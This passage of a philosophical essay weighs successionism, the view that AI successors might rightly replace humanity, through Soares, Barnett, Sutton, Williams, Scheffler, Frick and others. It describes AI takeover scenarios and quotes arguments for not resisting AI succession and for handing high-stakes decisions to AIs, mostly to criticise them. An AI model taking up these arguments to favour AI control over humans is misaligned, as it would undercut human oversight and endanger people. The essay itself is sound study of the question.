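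His argument is roughly that minds could want an enormous range of things, and only a tiny part of that range includes wanting every conscious being to flourish, whatever it is like. He thinks neither intelligence nor consciousness makes a mind more likely to want this, so AIs probably won't want it unless their builders learn how to make them want it.

Soares illustrates the last step with a story in which friendly humans meet an ant queen's drones in space. The drones say they would like to kill everyone and take their resources, but the humans are too strong. This puzzles the humans, who thought sentient beings naturally respected one another. The drones reply that only humans do. In another of his stories, an AI kills everybody and fills galaxies with puppet shows. The shows are extremely complex, because no two puppets speak the same lines, but they have no audience and the AI feels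 nothing. This outcome would meet a successionist's stated hope for "complexity" or "intelligence".

Philosophers disagree about the third step, since some think a sufficiently rational being would see that everyone's suffering matters. Clever people without a conscience are some evidence against this, though they may be less rational than they seem. It would be unwise to rely on every superintelligence working out the truth about morality and then acting on it.

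Soares has also put numbers on some very long-run possibilities, though he warns that they are off the cuff and unstable. If humanity somehow never built superintelligence, he gives a 50 per cent chance that evolved aliens would eventually overrun it, a 30 per cent chance that an AI built by aliens would, and a 20 per cent chance that humans would keep control of their part of the universe. He guesses that a third of technologically advanced alien species destroy themselves with their own AI. These figures explain why he thinks giving up superintelligence forever would be a catastrophe, but they are not estimates of how likely our own AI successors are to have good lives. He would also rather leave the future to a randomly chosen alien species than to an AI built by anything like present methods, which suggests that he does not care only about humans.

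Matthew Barnett, who co-founded an AI start-up and opposes most attempts to slow AI down, replies that the AIs that will actually exist will not be a random sample of all possible minds, because companies train them on human writing and shape them to suit human customers. He expects economic pressure to make them agents with complex preferences of their own, and he expects them to share many human social and moral concepts. He has pointed to the good behaviour of GPT-4, a model from 2023. He thought the simpler explanation was that its training had worked, though it might have been pretending to be ethical. He also doubts that humans are kinder by nature than an AI would be by default.

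Training on human culture is a reason to expect AIs to be less alien than Soares's ant queen. But a system can understand human morality without sharing it, and good behaviour from a model that people can still watch and correct is limited evidence about AIs that nobody can correct. A model's descriptions of joy and pain are also poor evidence that it feels either, because human writing is full of such descriptions and a model trained on it would probably produce them whether or not it had ever felt anything. Barnett's answer is therefore more useful for predicting what AIs would do with the future than for judging whether they would enjoy it.

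Barnett also differs from many of his opponents in thinking that a being's preferences can matter in themselves. One critic asked whether a thermostat, or a plant that grows towards the light, has preferences. Barnett replied that future AIs will clearly have more complex and meaningful preferences than either, which seems right. But people who think nothing matters to a being that feels nothing will still want to know whether the AIs are conscious.

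He also argues that we should suspend judgement because we don't know whether an AI civilisation would be far more valuable than a human one or far less. However, we know that human civilisation contains a lot of happiness, and we do not know this about any AI. If a stranger offered to swap a sealed box for your house, the contents might be worth more or less than the house, but you would want a good reason to think they were worth more before you agreed.

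### How much better they would have to be

A very large possible gain could in principle justify swapping the house for the box. Suppose that humans produce one unit of welfare from each unit of resources. AIs would produce *k* units if they had welfare at all, and the probability that they do is *p*. The expected welfare from giving a unit of resources to AIs is then

*p* · *k* + (1 − *p*) · 0 = *pk*

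so replacing humans raises expected welfare only if *pk* is greater than 1.

| Probability that AIs have welfare (*p*) | How many times human welfare they must yield (*k*) |
|---|---|
| 50% | more than 2 |
| 10% | more than 10 |
| 1% | more than 100 |
| 0.1% | more than 1,000 |

Nobody has good estimates of either number, and those in the table are only illustrations. But *k* could be large, because it rises if each AI lives better and if the same resources support more of them. If ten AIs could live on what one human uses, and each was twice as happy, *k* would be 20 and a *p* of just over 5 per cent would be enough. People who care about how well each individual lives, and not about the total, would ignore the number of AIs and put *k* at 2.

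The two numbers are also linked. If engineers simplify a mind so that it runs on less power, *k* may go up, but *p*, the chance that it feels anything, may go down. Copying a human brain in great detail should raise *p*, but the copy would probably lose much of the efficiency advantage. A single machine may therefore not have both the highest plausible *k* and the highest plausible *p*.

The formula leaves out the possibility that AIs have bad lives. Suppose that *p* is 50 per cent, and that if AIs are conscious there is an 80 per cent chance that they thrive, with *k* at 10, and a 20 per cent chance that they suffer terribly, with *k* at −50. The expected value is 0.5 × (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50), or −1, which is worse than an empty universe. Ignoring the risk of suffering would have given 5 and made replacement look attractive.

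An average can also hide the risk of a very bad outcome. With *p* at 10 per cent and *k* at 20, replacement doubles expected welfare, but there is a 90 per cent chance that all welfare disappears. Having many AIs would not reduce this risk much if they were all built the same way, because probably either all of them would be conscious or none would. Under the formula, replacement is better even when *p* is one in a million, if *k* is large enough, and many people would take this as a reason to distrust it.

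The argument also overlooks the option of waiting, which matters even to people who only want to maximise expected welfare. Replacement is permanent, but people may later learn whether AIs are conscious. With *p* at 20 per cent and *k* at 10, replacing humanity now has an expected value of 2. If people could first find out whether the AIs were conscious, and step aside only if the AIs were, the expected value would be 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1, or 2.8. Waiting would therefore be better unless the delay lost more than about 29 per cent of everything at stake. Waiting only helps if research can eventually answer the question well enough to change people's minds.

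The formula also leaves out rights, the grief of people who see their world ending, and everything else that isn't welfare. It compares only the two extremes in which one side gets everything. A successionist who relies on it has to defend these omissions as well as the numbers.

### Whether the case for delaying AI favours humans

Barnett's most interesting argument addresses people who already claim to be impartial. Many members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, want to delay advanced AI. They reason that even a tiny reduction in the risk of existential catastrophe is worth a long delay, because a catastrophe would destroy nearly all the value of a very long future, while a delay would only postpone that future slightly.

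Barnett replies that this reasoning applies much better to an asteroid than to AI. A large enough asteroid would leave nobody to build a civilisation, whereas AIs that wiped out humanity might build one across many galaxies, with at least as many good lives as humans would have created. A utilitarian, who wants as much welfare as possible regardless of who enjoys it, should therefore not treat the two as equally bad. He suspects that people who do so are really motivated by attachment to the human species, which he calls speciesist.

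In the threshold formula, if a future with humans has a value of 1, the AIs' future has a value of *pk*, and an AI takeover loses 1 − *pk*. If *pk* is 1 or more, impartial concern for welfare in the distant future gives no reason to fear a takeover. But if *pk* is 0.5, a takeover would lose half the value of an enormous future, and even a small reduction in the risk could justify years of delay. Barnett is therefore right that the usual argument omits a step, but that step may well be true. He accepts that a utilitarian could consistently support delay because AIs might lack consciousness or pursue worthless goals. He complains only that people seldom argue for this, although Soares does so at some length.

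Barnett also compares a takeover to the ordinary turnover of generations, in which everyone alive eventually dies and people not yet born come to run the world. One of his critics replied that the next generation shares our genes and culture, and so will probably share far more of our values than AIs will. A more obvious difference is that old people usually die before their grandchildren, while a violent takeover would kill the grandchildren too. Barnett agrees that this would be a disaster for everyone alive, and he does not want it to happen. He expects AIs to acquire legal rights and to work and trade within existing institutions. He would share some control over the future with them, much as we do with our children.

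He does not support delaying AI for the sake of people now alive, because he thinks it could cure diseases and slow ageing. In one calculation, he supposes that AI has a 2 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that a ten-year pause would halve that chance. If 68 million people die each year of the pause, and AI could have saved them, the pause leads to 680 million avoidable deaths, or about 8.3 per cent of the world's population. It reduces each person's risk of being killed by AI by only 1 percentage point.

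The break-even point is a reduction of about 0.83 percentage points for each year of pause. The critic he was arguing with expected a reduction of more than 1 point a year, which would mean the pause saves lives. The calculation also assumes that AI would prevent every death from the first year. If it prevented only half, the break-even point would fall to about 0.4 points. More importantly for successionism, the calculation gives no weight to anyone born later, human or artificial, so we can't use it to decide which of them should inherit the world.

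Barnett doubts that most people care very much about the species either. He imagines a choice between two futures. In the first, everyone now alive enjoys a century of utopia, then dies painlessly and is replaced by sentient aliens. In the second, everyone endures two hellish years, then dies in pain and is replaced by new humans. He expects most people to choose the first. They probably would, but that wouldn't show that they care little about the species, since most people are fond of their family home and few would endure two years of torture to keep it.

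### Sutton's prediction

Richard Sutton begins by forecasting that AIs, or humans augmented by AI, will inevitably take over. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons: no government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view about how to run the world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

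Patel accepted all four reasons, but they are open to doubt. Countries have sometimes stopped doing dangerous things without a world government, as they did when they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Giving up something as profitable as AI would be harder, but it may still be possible. The cleverest people do not usually run things, and university departments, for example, are not especially powerful. Sutton could reply that the gap between superintelligence and humans would be more like the gap between humans and chimpanzees, and humans have far more power than chimpanzees.

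Even a perfect forecast would not show that succession was good. Sutton partly agrees, since he told Patel that it could have good, less good or bad outcomes, and separately encouraged people to feel positive about it. In his view the universe has passed through four great stages, from dust to stars, then planets and life, and now designed beings. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas people will understand the minds they design and be able to change them. He thinks we should be proud of this. He also thinks we can choose whether to regard the AIs as our offspring or as strangers who ought to horrify us.

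Patel objected that kinship is not much reassurance. The Nazis were human, and if we expected the next generation to be Nazis, we would worry about handing power to them. Sutton answered that most people already have little influence over the world, and that humanity's record is far from perfect. He said people who think the present is pretty bad, as he does, will naturally be more open to change. But a person can think the present is bad and still want to know what will replace it. As Patel pointed out, Russians tired of the tsar had good reason to ask what kind of change was on offer before they supported it.

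Sutton also warned against feeling entitled to the future because we were here first. He called it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go the way one wants, and suggested that people focus on their own goals and families, which they can control much better. This modesty is attractive, but it also applies to the builders of superintelligence, who would be deciding the future for everyone else, including people whose goal is for their grandchildren to grow up.

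Some of his public remarks are less mild. Truthdig, a hostile source, quotes him as accepting that AIs might "displace us from existence" and urging people not to resist the succession. In Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), he says biological extinction is not the point, because our understanding and consciousness can continue "without meat humans". Yoshua Bengio, another eminent AI researcher, told Jacobin that people with such views were playing dice with humanity's future, and that this ought to be a crime.

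But near the end of the conversation with Patel, Sutton said it was very important that any change be voluntary and not imposed on people. He has also taken part in a public discussion of a future in which humans and AIs live together as equals, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*. If he means what he said about voluntary change, people who do not want to be replaced are entitled to refuse, and it is hard to see how he could also tell them not to resist.

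### Higher goods and the direction of the universe

Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, describes Faggella's view, with some uncertainty, as a duty to give rise to a superior species and then step aside. The duty concerns "potentia", which Shapiro takes to mean something like the spark of life. It does not depend on how much welfare the successor could get from an acre of land. A comparison can make the idea more attractive. A snail can't enjoy music, friendship or mathematics, and it would have been a pity if life had stopped at snails. A mind as far above us as we are above snails might enjoy goods that we can't imagine, and it would be a pity to stop before reaching those too.

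The comparison is a good reason to think that humans do not already know everything worth having, but a much weaker reason to hand over the world. We would have to recognise a worthy successor before stepping aside, and the argument assumes that we could not understand the goods that made it worthy. A machine that had found something wonderful might look the same to us as one with an elaborate and pointless obsession. Even if we had a reliable test, we would still need a reason for humans to leave, since the continued existence of snails does not make human music any worse.

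People can want artificial descendants without wanting to be replaced by them. Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that making them could give our own lives more meaning, partly because human-like lives would then continue in the universe after we die. This argument supports creating such beings without supporting the end of humanity.

Verdon argues that the universe tends towards more intelligent systems and that we should help it along. But if the tendency is strong enough, it will continue without our help, and if it isn't, we need some other reason to help. People sensibly resist some natural tendencies, using paint to slow rust and medicine to slow the body's decay. Verdon also hopes to preserve consciousness. If physicists discovered that the universe tended towards unconscious machines, he would have to choose between the two, and he would presumably choose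 consciousness.

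## The defence from loyalty to our own kind

Someone could accept that AI successors would live better lives than ours and still object to replacement simply because humans are our own kind. This objection counts as a bias under the impartial argument for replacement. Bernard Williams (2006) gives the best-known defence of the objection in *The Human Prejudice*.

### Mattering to us and mattering to the universe

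Williams begins with the old idea that humans have a definite degree of importance in the scheme of things. Renaissance writers usually rated it very high. Martin Luther thought humans were wretched and fallen, but that their fall was a central concern of God's. When Bertrand Russell dwelt on how small the earth is and how vast space is, he seems to have been rating humans very low on the same scale. Williams thinks there is no such scale, because the universe has no point of view from which human activities could be important or trivial.

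We do have a point of view, and humans matter a great deal from it. A woman can say that her brother's wedding is important without thinking that it is historically important. In the same way, people can give humans special consideration because humans are more important to us, without believing that humans are more important than other creatures in any absolute sense.

Critics reply that a preference without a reason is just a prejudice. Williams answers that "it's a human being" is already a reason. When we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send fire engines without asking how intelligent they are. The philosopher Peter Singer would judge each individual by traits such as self-awareness, rationality and autonomy instead of by species. Williams asks why those traits are relevant if being human is not, since we value both. If the answer is that the universe is better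 for containing such traits, it relies again on the cosmic scale.

Singer thinks suffering is what ultimately matters. Utilitarians like him often imagine an ideal observer who knows of all the suffering in the world and cares about all of it equally. Williams imagines being this observer for a few seconds. He thinks that feeling every creature's pain as vividly as one's own would be unbearable, and that anyone who acted on it would destroy the planet to make it stop. He concludes that sympathy makes sense only as part of a human life, in which people can extend it to strangers and animals but can't feel it equally for everything.

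This is the least convincing part of the essay. An observer who also felt every creature's joy might want the planet to carry on. And people can follow an impartial standard without feeling what everyone else feels, as a health minister does when she gives every patient's pain the same weight.

Williams's attack on the idea of a cosmic scale works well against successionists like Verdon, who talk as though the universe had a direction and we ought to help it along. It is less damaging to Shiller, who can say that a good life is good for whoever lives it, and that humans, by their own standards, should care about that wherever it happens. So Williams shows that nothing outside human concerns can overrule our attachment to humanity, but other human concerns still might.

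### Williams's aliens

Humans need only ask how they should treat other animals, because no other animal can argue back. Williams imagines visitors from another planet who can. If we asked only how we should treat these visitors, we would badly underestimate the problem. AIs that could argue for their own interests would put us in the same position, so a follower of Williams can't treat them merely as equipment.

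Hostile visitors are a fairly easy case. Robert Nozick argued that if people may eat animals because they are less intelligent, sufficiently intelligent visitors may eat people. Williams thinks it would be crazy to debate the visitors' rights at that point, and that we would defend ourselves as we would against a tiger.

Williams learns more from imagining alien visitors who mean well. Some have faces that seem to seethe with worms, but want only to live closely with us. Others are quite good-looking and have been much better than us at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much attachment to one's own species or culture leads to conflict, so they propose to rid us of that attachment painlessly. Some humans would collaborate, while others would resist under a banner such as "Defend humanity". The resisters would be appealing to loyalty to their species. Williams considers this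 a perfectly coherent ethical idea, and one that people already use whenever they help someone just because she is human. They rarely need to spell it out, because no other creature on earth can appeal to the same idea on behalf of a different species.

Williams grants that the collaborators may rely on principles that humans and aliens both accept, and that if such principles override local attachments, the collaborators must win the argument. He then supposes that the aliens, still benevolent, fair-minded and well informed about our history, decide that our prejudices are incurable and that this part of the universe will never be better until they remove us. People who have promised to set aside every merely human attachment might have to agree. If they hesitated, they could not be sure that their hesitation was more than another selfish prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left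 at this point is "Which side are you on?"

The question is a good test of how far someone will follow an argument, but it doesn't prove that species loyalty is the reason to stop. A would-be collaborator could refuse because killing innocent people is wrong, whoever does it and however much better the universe would be. People can also ask the same question in support of bad causes. A German who passed military secrets to the Allies in 1943 was disloyal to his country, but he was right to do it. Loyalty can therefore matter without always being decisive.

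Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams against Singer and Savulescu. Savulescu objects that Williams underestimates how much speciesism resembles racism, ignores how arbitrary species membership is, and relies on internalism about reasons. Internalism is roughly the view that people have a reason to do something only if it connects with something they already care about. If it is true, a successionist who feels nothing for humanity as such may have no reason to be loyal to it.

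### Preferring one's own kind as one prefers family

Nina Panickssery, an AI researcher who by her own account often rants against successionism, concedes that it would be hard to justify a definition of value on which only biological humans counted. She rests her case on preference instead. She prefers her relatives to randomly chosen people with similar traits, and she would not have them killed or sterilised so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place. She feels the same way about her species. Her argument can be put in three steps:

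1. People may prefer their own family to others who are just as good or better.
2. They may do so because the family is theirs, and not because it is the best.
3. Humanity is also theirs, so they may prefer it to better successors.

Killing or sterilising anyone's relatives would be wrong, so her example proves less than it seems to. But a milder example supports the first two steps. Few parents would swap their daughter for a cleverer and kinder girl, even if they knew another family would love their daughter just as much.

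The third step is more doubtful. Parents have a history with their daughter, but nobody has met more than a tiny fraction of the eight billion people alive, let alone those who will live in a thousand years. Panickssery says that biology hardwired the preference into her, but this alone can't justify it. One commenter replied that he has a hardwired desire to hurt people who vigorously oppose him, which he works very hard to suppress. People should act on an inborn preference only if it still seems right after some reflection. Love of one's family plainly passes this test, and love of humanity probably does too, since most people who think about it calmly are not ashamed of it.

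The philosopher Jonathan Bennett was even franker, describing his "strong, personal, unprincipled preference" that human life should continue (quoted in Crocker, 2021, *Is It Future Generations That Are Important?*). He wanted the future to contain descendants of the people now alive, not just any animals that fit the same description. He thought it would be a great shame if this "great biological and spiritual adventure" stopped.

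Panickssery also cares about descent, but she doesn't ask humans to stay as they are. She would accept very gradual improvement if each generation came from the last and endorsed the next. This is how our apelike ancestors became human. She contrasts this with a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps, and take over the planet. The llamas might be excellent, but the chimps would have no special reason to be pleased.

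### What we would lose if nobody came after us

Panickssery starts from a feeling that successionists may not share. In his lectures *The Afterlife* (2012), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler tries to show that nearly everyone depends on humanity going on, including people who have never thought about it. By "afterlife" he means only that other people will live after we die.

Scheffler asks his listeners to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after their death. Most people would be horrified even though they wouldn't be there to see it, so people evidently care about things other than their own experiences. Few would first weigh the end of all love and creativity against the end of all torture and oppression to decide whether the news was good. Scheffler thinks that valuing something comes very close to wanting it to last.

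They might also lose interest in what they were doing. A cancer researcher can work happily on a cure she doesn't expect anyone to find in her lifetime, but she would have much less reason to carry on if there would soon be no patients. Much the same is true of people who reform institutions, make bridges safer in earthquakes, write for future readers or keep up a tradition.

In the asteroid story, the people we love die early, which would be horrifying by itself. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which nobody has given birth for more than 25 years. Nobody has to die early, but society still sinks into apathy. People even lose interest in sex, and the British government opens pornography shops to revive it. Scheffler supposes only that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities. He calls this the afterlife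 conjecture.

He concludes from it that, in some ways, the existence of strangers who have not yet been born matters more to us than our own survival. Everyone now alive will be dead fairly soon, and we don't treat that as a catastrophe, but we would if nobody were going to be born after us.

One could reply that people in the novel despair because they grew up expecting a future and then lost it, but Scheffler thinks that people who had always known they were the last generation would lack confidence from the start. He admits that this is speculation, and people might do better than he fears. They could still make friends, climb mountains and cook for one another, and some might find this enough for a good life while still lamenting that nobody would come after them. His conjecture seems more plausible for projects that need a future, such as medical research, than for everyday activities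 such as sharing a meal.

If Scheffler is right, dying out would harm people more than Shiller assumes. The New Atlantis' *Humanity Does Not Strike Back* quotes the critic Adam Kirsch, who thinks that if our species had only fifty years left, the projects that give our lives meaning would become absurd. The review adds that people would have to keep things running until the end and might see no point in it. But if humanity shrank over 750 years, a cancer researcher alive today would still have centuries of future patients to help. Most of the harm would fall on the last few generations.

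Shiller could also say that those generations would have AIs to carry on their work. Crocker develops a version of this reply, in which a party of aliens crash-lands on earth when the youngest people in James's story are in their seventies. The aliens are curious, and soon they are debating whether Hamlet was really mad and helping a man with his collection of beer-bottle caps. Crocker thinks the remaining humans would still regret their extinction, but much less than if their whole culture were going to disappear with them. In another example, aliens kidnap the residents of a city and bring up their descendants knowing nothing of earthly culture. Those descendants would be biologically human, but they could not continue anything we had begun. Crocker concludes that Scheffler's reasons have more to do with culture than with human generations, and that whether AIs could take over the role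 of those generations depends almost entirely on whether AIs could be conscious.

This is the most serious objection to using Scheffler against successionism, though it applies to some projects better than others. Conscious AIs could go on performing *Don Giovanni* and proving theorems. But they would have no use for a cure for cancer, and if they didn't eat, a family recipe would be only a historical document to them. Scheffler also thinks we want a personal relation to the future, so that it seems more like "a party one had to leave early" than a gathering of strangers. Some people could feel this way about AIs they had known for years, but few could about AIs that had read a great deal and never met them. So Scheffler gives people good reason to want successors who care about the same things, but a somewhat weaker reason to insist that those successors be human.

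### Humanity as something worth keeping

Scheffler's argument depends on what people happen to care about. In *On the survival of humanity*, Johann Frick (2017) contrasts two possible moral reasons to keep humanity going. One is to have as many happy lives as possible. The other is that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, and that sustaining it is the right way to respond to that value.

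Frick's proposal helps people who hold two beliefs that are hard to combine. Most people do not think the world becomes worse when a couple decides against a third child, even if the child would have been happy. Philosophers call this the intuition of neutrality. But most people also think it would be terrible if nobody ever had a child again, and it is hard to see what would be lost if an extra happy life adds nothing to the value of the world. If humanity has final value, people can have a reason to keep it going without having a reason to make it as large as possible. In the same way, a library that owns the only manuscript of a great poem has a strong reason to protect it, but no comparable reason to print a million copies.

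The philosopher John Broome objects that neutrality is "greedy". Suppose a policy makes everyone now alive slightly worse off but also leads to the birth of some happy people. If the births are neutral, the harm should make the policy bad overall. But on a common precise version of neutrality, the births make it impossible to rank the outcomes with and without the policy. The policy is then no longer worse, and the births seem to cancel out the harm. Frick discusses this objection at some length. If it succeeds, people have less reason to look for an alternative to counting happy lives, but humanity could still have final value.

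On Frick's view, a successionist can't justify replacing humanity just by pointing to a larger number of happy AIs, any more than a library could justify burning a manuscript by buying ten thousand paperbacks. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, groups Frick with G. A. Cohen, who thought we should often keep existing valuable things even when we could replace them with better ones. But final value need not be infinite, so enough happiness might still outweigh it. An AI civilisation might also acquire final value once it existed, which would be a reason to keep both civilisations rather than exchange one for the other.

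It is also unclear what exactly has the value. The paper *‘Humanity’* questions whether people who use the word just mean all living humans. They seem to mean something more like a corporate body that exists independently of its members, as an orchestra can survive the departure of every player who founded it. If humanity is like that, AIs might conceivably join until no humans were left. Frick leaves open what would count as humanity surviving.

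Humanity may not need any influence to survive. A few thousand people on a well-run reserve might be enough, just as a single copy is enough to preserve the poem. But conservationists call a species that survives only in captivity "extinct in the wild", and they don't regard this as success. If humanity is valuable because of a history that people have made for themselves, preserving it would mean letting them continue to make it, and Frick's argument would support the whole pro-human view. If its value lies only in humans existing, the argument supports only their survival.

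### Why not loyalty to race?

Much of Williams's defence becomes sinister if "species" is replaced with "race". A white supremacist can also say that white people are more important to him, that he needs no further reason, and that everyone must choose a side. Anyone who thinks people may be loyal to their species needs to explain why he may not be loyal to his race.

Williams answers that racists have seldom treated "he's black" as a sufficient reason. When challenged, they made false claims about intelligence or character, which served to keep the system going. He thinks "it's a human being" needs no such support. Many racists did argue this way, but a more careful one could admit that no race is superior and say that he simply prefers his own. We would still object to him, so false claims can't be all that is wrong with racism.

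Williams also points out that a white man who thinks the only question about black people is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced, since black people can speak for themselves and animals can't. This difference would disappear if AIs could speak for themselves, so his reply is weakest in the case that matters here. People who decided the future of articulate, conscious AIs without listening to them would look much more like racists than people who trap mice do.

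A better reply is that humanity is a group whose members share a moral life. People everywhere make promises, quarrel, forgive, marry, bring up children and hold one another responsible, and they can do these things together whatever their colour. A white bus driver in Birmingham shares far more of her life with the black colleague who covers her shifts than with a white stranger in Tasmania. If she put racial loyalty first, she would be ignoring a real relationship for the sake of a superficial resemblance. Loyalty to humanity would instead mean extending her loyalty to everyone with whom she could have such a relationship.

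This reply explains quite well why the two loyalties differ, and it can cover babies and people with severe dementia, because they have parents, children and friends who treat them as members of the group. But it gives no permanent reason to exclude AIs. If some AIs came to make promises, keep friends and answer for what they did, they would share in the moral life, and loyalty would have to include them. Someone who is pro-human can welcome this, but someone who thinks humans must always come first cannot use this reply without explaining why the group should stop admitting members.

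Another reply is that loyalty can justify favouring your own but never harming others. A father may pay for his daughter's piano lessons, but he may not injure another child to help her win a competition. On this view, racism is wrong because racists harm people or deny them what they are owed, and species loyalty is acceptable as long as it does neither.

Whether favouring one's own kind wrongs others depends on whether one is giving away something that is one's own to give. An employer who hires only white people may call this a favour to them, but he wrongs everyone else who applies, because people should have a fair chance at jobs. A woman who leaves her savings to a Yiddish theatre favours her own people and wrongs nobody. Humans could therefore keep their homes, spend their own money on human art and decline to build their replacements without wronging any AI. They would wrong conscious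 AIs by enslaving them or letting them suffer to save a little electricity. The hard cases involve things nobody owns yet, such as distant galaxies, and reserving all of these for humans would look rather like the employer's policy.

Williams also notes that many critically minded people dislike group loyalty in dominant groups but approve of it, up to a point, in subordinate ones. He does not explain why, but presumably they think loyalty helps weak groups protect themselves and helps strong groups keep others down. Humans now have nearly all the power over AIs, so they should be suspicious of their loyalty to their own kind. That loyalty would be much easier to defend in a future dominated by superintelligence, where humans would be the weaker group.

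### A fleet that harms nobody

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander imagines that scientists detect an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take the earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than humans and presumably conscious, with hopes and dreams of their own. Alexander bets that if humans could stop them with something like a microbe or a computer virus, even Larry Page would side with the humans. He doesn't think this is speciesist, just as it wasn't racist for Native Americans to not want English colonists to wipe them out. He argues that people have rights to life, liberty and property, and that aliens who would ignore those rights are less superior than they think.

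Loyalty and rights both give humans a reason to fight this fleet, so the case can't show which one justifies fighting. Suppose instead that the aliens settle on Mars and a few uninhabited islands, for which they pay a fair price. They obey our laws and are delightful company. Over the next few centuries people have fewer and fewer children, not under any pressure but because life is very pleasant without children. Eventually the last human dies in her sleep at 110, with alien friends at her bedside.

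Nobody's rights have been violated, so someone who cares only about rights has no complaint, but a loyal person would still think something terrible had happened. Alexander himself seems inclined to disagree with the loyal person, because humans may simply die out in the story about AI that he calls optimistic. The table compares this case with three others.

| Case | Someone who relies on rights | Someone loyal to humanity |
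|---|---|---|
| A fleet comes to kill everyone | Humans may fight | Humans should fight |
| Wise visitors painlessly remove our attachments without asking | They wrong us, because nobody agreed | We should resist, even if we would be happier afterwards |
| Visitors harm nobody, and humans freely dwindle away | Nobody does anything wrong | It is a great loss, and people have a reason to prevent it |
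| Humans kill peaceful visitors to make their own future safer | Humans commit an atrocity | It may be tempting, unless loyalty excludes harm |

The last row is a good reason not to rely on loyalty alone. In the third row, rights leave something out, and the analogy with racism is most uncomfortable, because white nationalists also complain that white people are dwindling. The difference is that if humanity dwindles to nothing, nobody has grandchildren. People in a population that changes colour through intermarriage still have grandchildren, who can carry on everything worth carrying on, so they lose nothing that a decent person should mind losing.

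A better comparison is a Cherokee mother who sends her son to a Cherokee-language school. She wants her people to continue as a people, she has a language and a history to pass on, and she takes nothing from anyone. Humans in the third case could similarly make it easier to raise children, start schools and clubs, and tell young people why it would be a pity to stop having children. They would have no right to force anyone to have a baby, since nobody owes humanity the use of her body.

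### What loyalty can establish

Loyalty most easily supports a permission to refuse replacement. If parents may keep their daughter when they could exchange her for a better girl, humans may decline to step aside for better successors, provided they do not wrong those successors. This answers anyone who says that we are obliged to make way. It does not fully answer Shiller, who claims only that making way would be good and decent, because an act can be admirable even when people are permitted not to do it, as with giving a kidney to a stranger.

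A duty to resist replacement is harder to establish. Duties of loyalty usually come from something people have done together, such as making promises or relying on one another for years, and a recluse who dislikes people may have done very little of either. In later work Scheffler gives four kinds of reason to care about future generations, based on interest, love, valuation and reciprocity, but the philosopher Hilary Greaves notes in a review that he does not offer them as reasons of moral duty. Somebody who felt no love for humanity might be missing something without doing anything wrong. An engineer who built humanity's replacement would be doing wrong mainly because of what he did to everyone else without asking them. His disloyalty would make the wrong worse, as it does when a thief robs his own brother.

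The hardest part of defending loyalty to our own kind is giving a reason that AIs should accept too. If humans may favour humans because they are human, AIs may favour their own kind for the same reason, and AIs might be much stronger than humans. Panickssery, who sees part of this problem, says it would be odd to tell other people that they ought to prefer her family to their own, but she expects them to agree that everyone should be free to prefer their own family. AIs could accept the same principle, which would give them a reason to let humans look after their own kind, but not a reason to share her preference for humans.

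Scheffler's argument could also persuade AIs that cared about the people alive at the time, since ending the human line might make those people's lives feel pointless even if no one physically harmed them. Frick's argument applies most widely, because anyone who can recognise that something is valuable for its own sake has a reason to preserve it, as humans do when they try to save whales. But an AI might think humanity less valuable than we do, or decide that keeping a few humans in a reserve was enough. AIs that cared about none of these things would, like Williams's tiger, be unmoved by our loyalty to our own kind.

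## Defences from rights, uncertainty and compromise

A person who feels no loyalty to humanity can still think it wrong to kill people, reckless to destroy something nobody could bring back, and foolish to fight over a universe with room for everyone. These reasons don't assume that humans are special, so AIs could accept them too.

### Rights that a larger total does not cancel

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues for resisting the alien fleet because basic rights "trump" the newcomers' merits, and he applies the same reasoning to AIs. If people have such rights, a gain in welfare can't simply outweigh them. For example, a hospital may not take a healthy visitor's heart, liver and kidneys to save four dying patients.

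The argument has four steps:

1. Killing, confining or robbing living people violates their rights.
2. Violating someone's rights is wrong even when it would increase total welfare.
3. Anyone who replaced humanity by force would have to kill, confine or rob people.
4. So replacing humanity by force would be wrong, however good the successors' lives were.

Utilitarians reject the second step, and many people who accept it make an exception when enough is at stake. The utilitarian blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) relies on this exception in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, an essay written as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation. The essay argues that humans should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions, provided that the AIs think carefully about ethics and revise their values as they learn. It answers the objection that this would disenfranchise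 humans by arguing that taking away one person's vote would be justified if it prevented a war that would wipe out a continent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom once estimated that there could be a quadrillion digital minds for every human. If AIs looked after those minds better than humans would, billions of beings might benefit for each human who lost influence.

One can accept the war example and still doubt the conclusion. The war would kill people who already exist and have rights, whereas most of the digital minds do not exist yet, and many people think that nobody is wronged if they never do. Losing a vote is also much less serious than losing one's life, so stakes that justify the loss of a vote might not justify the loss of a life. The argument from the war is much stronger if the digital minds already exist and humans are mistreating them, because both sides then have rights.

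Rights to life, liberty and property would let people survive, run their own lives and keep their homes, but would not give them a say in collective decisions. A right to vote would, though conscious AIs could claim that right too. Bentham's Bulldog regards giving them political rights as squarely in the liberal tradition, and expects that they would then make nearly all decisions because they would be so numerous. If 8 billion humans shared an electorate with 8 trillion AIs, humans would have about 0.1 per cent of the votes. Humanity could therefore lose power without any injustice, even with everybody's rights respected, unless the constitution reserved some powers for humans as a group.

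Rights also do very little to protect a lineage, because they belong to people who exist, and a child who is never conceived has no claim to be born. If birth rates stayed low, humanity could die out without anyone's rights being violated, as in the story of the delightful alien neighbours.

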